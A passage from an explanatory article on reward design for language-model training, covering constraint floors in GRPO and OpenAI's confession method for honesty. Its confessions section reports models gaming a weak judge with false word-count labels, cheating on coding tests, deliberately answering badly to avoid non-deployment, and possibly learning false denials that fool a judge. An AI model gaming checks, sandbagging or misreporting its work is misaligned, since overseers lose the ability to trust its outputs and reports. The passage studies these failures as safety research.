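If a floor takes a long time to reach, the multiplier can become so large in the meantime that it destabilizes training, according to *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The paper's remedy is to make all the weights sum to one.

### Evidence for and against floors

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined floors with GRPO. In a test on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, brevity was the main term, and correctness, format and giving a whole number as the answer each had a floor. They compared two ways of combining the terms, along with GDPO and PPO-Lagrangian, an older method that uses floors and a second network to estimate rewards:

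| Model size | GDPO | Floors, GRPO on the summed terms | Floors, each term normalized first | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% right, 297 tokens | 64.0% right, 247 tokens | 71.2% right, 293 tokens | 60.4% right, 347 tokens |
| 3 billion | 77.0% right, 330 tokens | 75.1% right, 335 tokens | 80.2% right, 350 tokens | 64.2% right, 753 tokens |
| 7 billion | 76.8% right, 127 tokens | 73.1% right, 120 tokens | 88.7% right, 257 tokens | 89.1% right, 328 tokens |

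For the smallest model, floors with per-term normalization gave eight points more accuracy than GDPO at the same response length. For the largest, they also gave more accuracy, but the responses were twice as long, so GDPO with a smaller weight on brevity might have done as well. Floors without per-term normalization were less accurate than GDPO on the two larger models.

That last result more likely comes from too little variation in the constraint term than from GRPO's shared denominator, which Girgis and colleagues blame. When few responses break a constraint, or nearly all of them do, the term varies too little for its multiplier to have its full effect. Hu and colleagues showed that dividing by the shared denominator doesn't change the terms' relative weights within a group.

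In a second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model planned routes for a simulated car. Before this training, it stayed within the drivable area in 78.9 percent of scenes. With four equally weighted terms, each normalized separately, that fell to 66.1 percent as the model learned to make faster progress. With a floor of 99 percent on this measure, it rose to 92.8 percent, still short of the floor. A stricter reward, which dropped to zero after any serious violation, lowered the model's overall driving score from 0.651 to 0.612, while training with floors raised it to 0.774. On a harder set of scenes, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.536, slightly higher than the new method's 0.516.

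A third experiment confirmed that when a constraint allows some violations, models use that allowance. A program crossing a grid was allowed to step on lava or run low on battery up to 1 percent of the time. With per-term normalization, its violations rose toward that limit during training.

### Rewarding an admission separately from the answer

Honesty about mistakes is hard to add to an ordinary composite reward, because admitting a fault can lower the scores for correctness or user approval. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a design that avoids this problem. After answering, the model is prompted to write a separate confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, explains whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

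A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score affects only the confession. A model that cheated on a programming test and got full marks can therefore admit it, earn the honesty reward and keep the reward for its answer. This restriction also removes an incentive to cheat in order to have something easy to confess. Damani and colleagues found a similar benefit from restricting the confidence penalty. When they applied it to the whole response without a correctness term, accuracy fell to zero, but when they applied it only to the confidence statement and the analysis before it, accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent.

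The design works only if honesty is the easiest way to score well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that if a false confession fools the judge half of the time, an honest one earns a higher reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half of the time. They argue that honest confessions will usually meet this condition, because a model that cheated can show exactly how, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

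OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with prescribed numbers of words, and it learned to put a label such as "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length. The judge became worse at catching bad answers as training went on. But the model's confessions, scored by the same judge, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

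OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5's reasoning model to confess and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. If the model misbehaved in 40 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about one violation in nine. Most of the failures to confess happened when the model was confused about what it had done.

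In a follow-up with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that the model became more likely to admit that its misbehavior had broken an instruction, while its reports changed little when it had behaved well. Results seemed to get worse on one test, where the prompt warned that a model scoring above 50 percent would not be deployed and some models answered badly on purpose. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers on this test without admitting why.

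A reply on the forum LessWrong, *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, objects that when a model claims nothing is wrong, checking the claim is as hard as checking the answer itself. A more capable model might learn which false denials the judge accepts, and then honesty would no longer be the easiest way to score well. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly about what people ask but not about what they didn't think to ask. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and stresses that confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it.

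### The best model and the trained model

The four designs make different promises about the best possible model, and each leaves something open during training:

| Design | What holds for the best model | Condition | What can still go wrong in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based bonus | It is the same as without the bonus | Zero potential at the end | A poor potential slows or misdirects learning |
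| Squared-error confidence term | It gives the likeliest answer with honest confidence | A right answer earns at least as much as the largest penalty | Accuracy can fall on hard problems |
| Floor on a term | It meets the floor and has the highest main score among models that do | Some model can meet the floor | The weight can overshoot, or the model can fall short |
| Separate confession | Confessing honestly costs the answer nothing | The judge accepts honest confessions more often than false ones | Confession training can still change the answers |

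The guarantees about the confidence term and the floor assume that training raises the average reward, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can break that assumption. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem and reports 10 percent confidence. It attempts the problem in three responses, and in a fourth it gives up and reports zero confidence. An attempt earns 0.01 on average, slightly more than the 0 for giving up. But all three attempts fail 73 percent of the time. The rewards are then −0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0, and the response that gave up gets an advantage of +1.73. Over all possible outcomes, giving up has an average advantage of about +1.1. Without the division, trying has the slightly higher average advantage. Damani and colleagues left the division out of their training, but their stated reason was that this might help when a model's confidence is extremely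 wrong.

Confessions avoid this kind of competition because their reward is never added to the answer's reward. But training the confession can still change the answer, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. Detecting such side effects requires comparing the model with one trained the same way without confessions, and OpenAI trained one.
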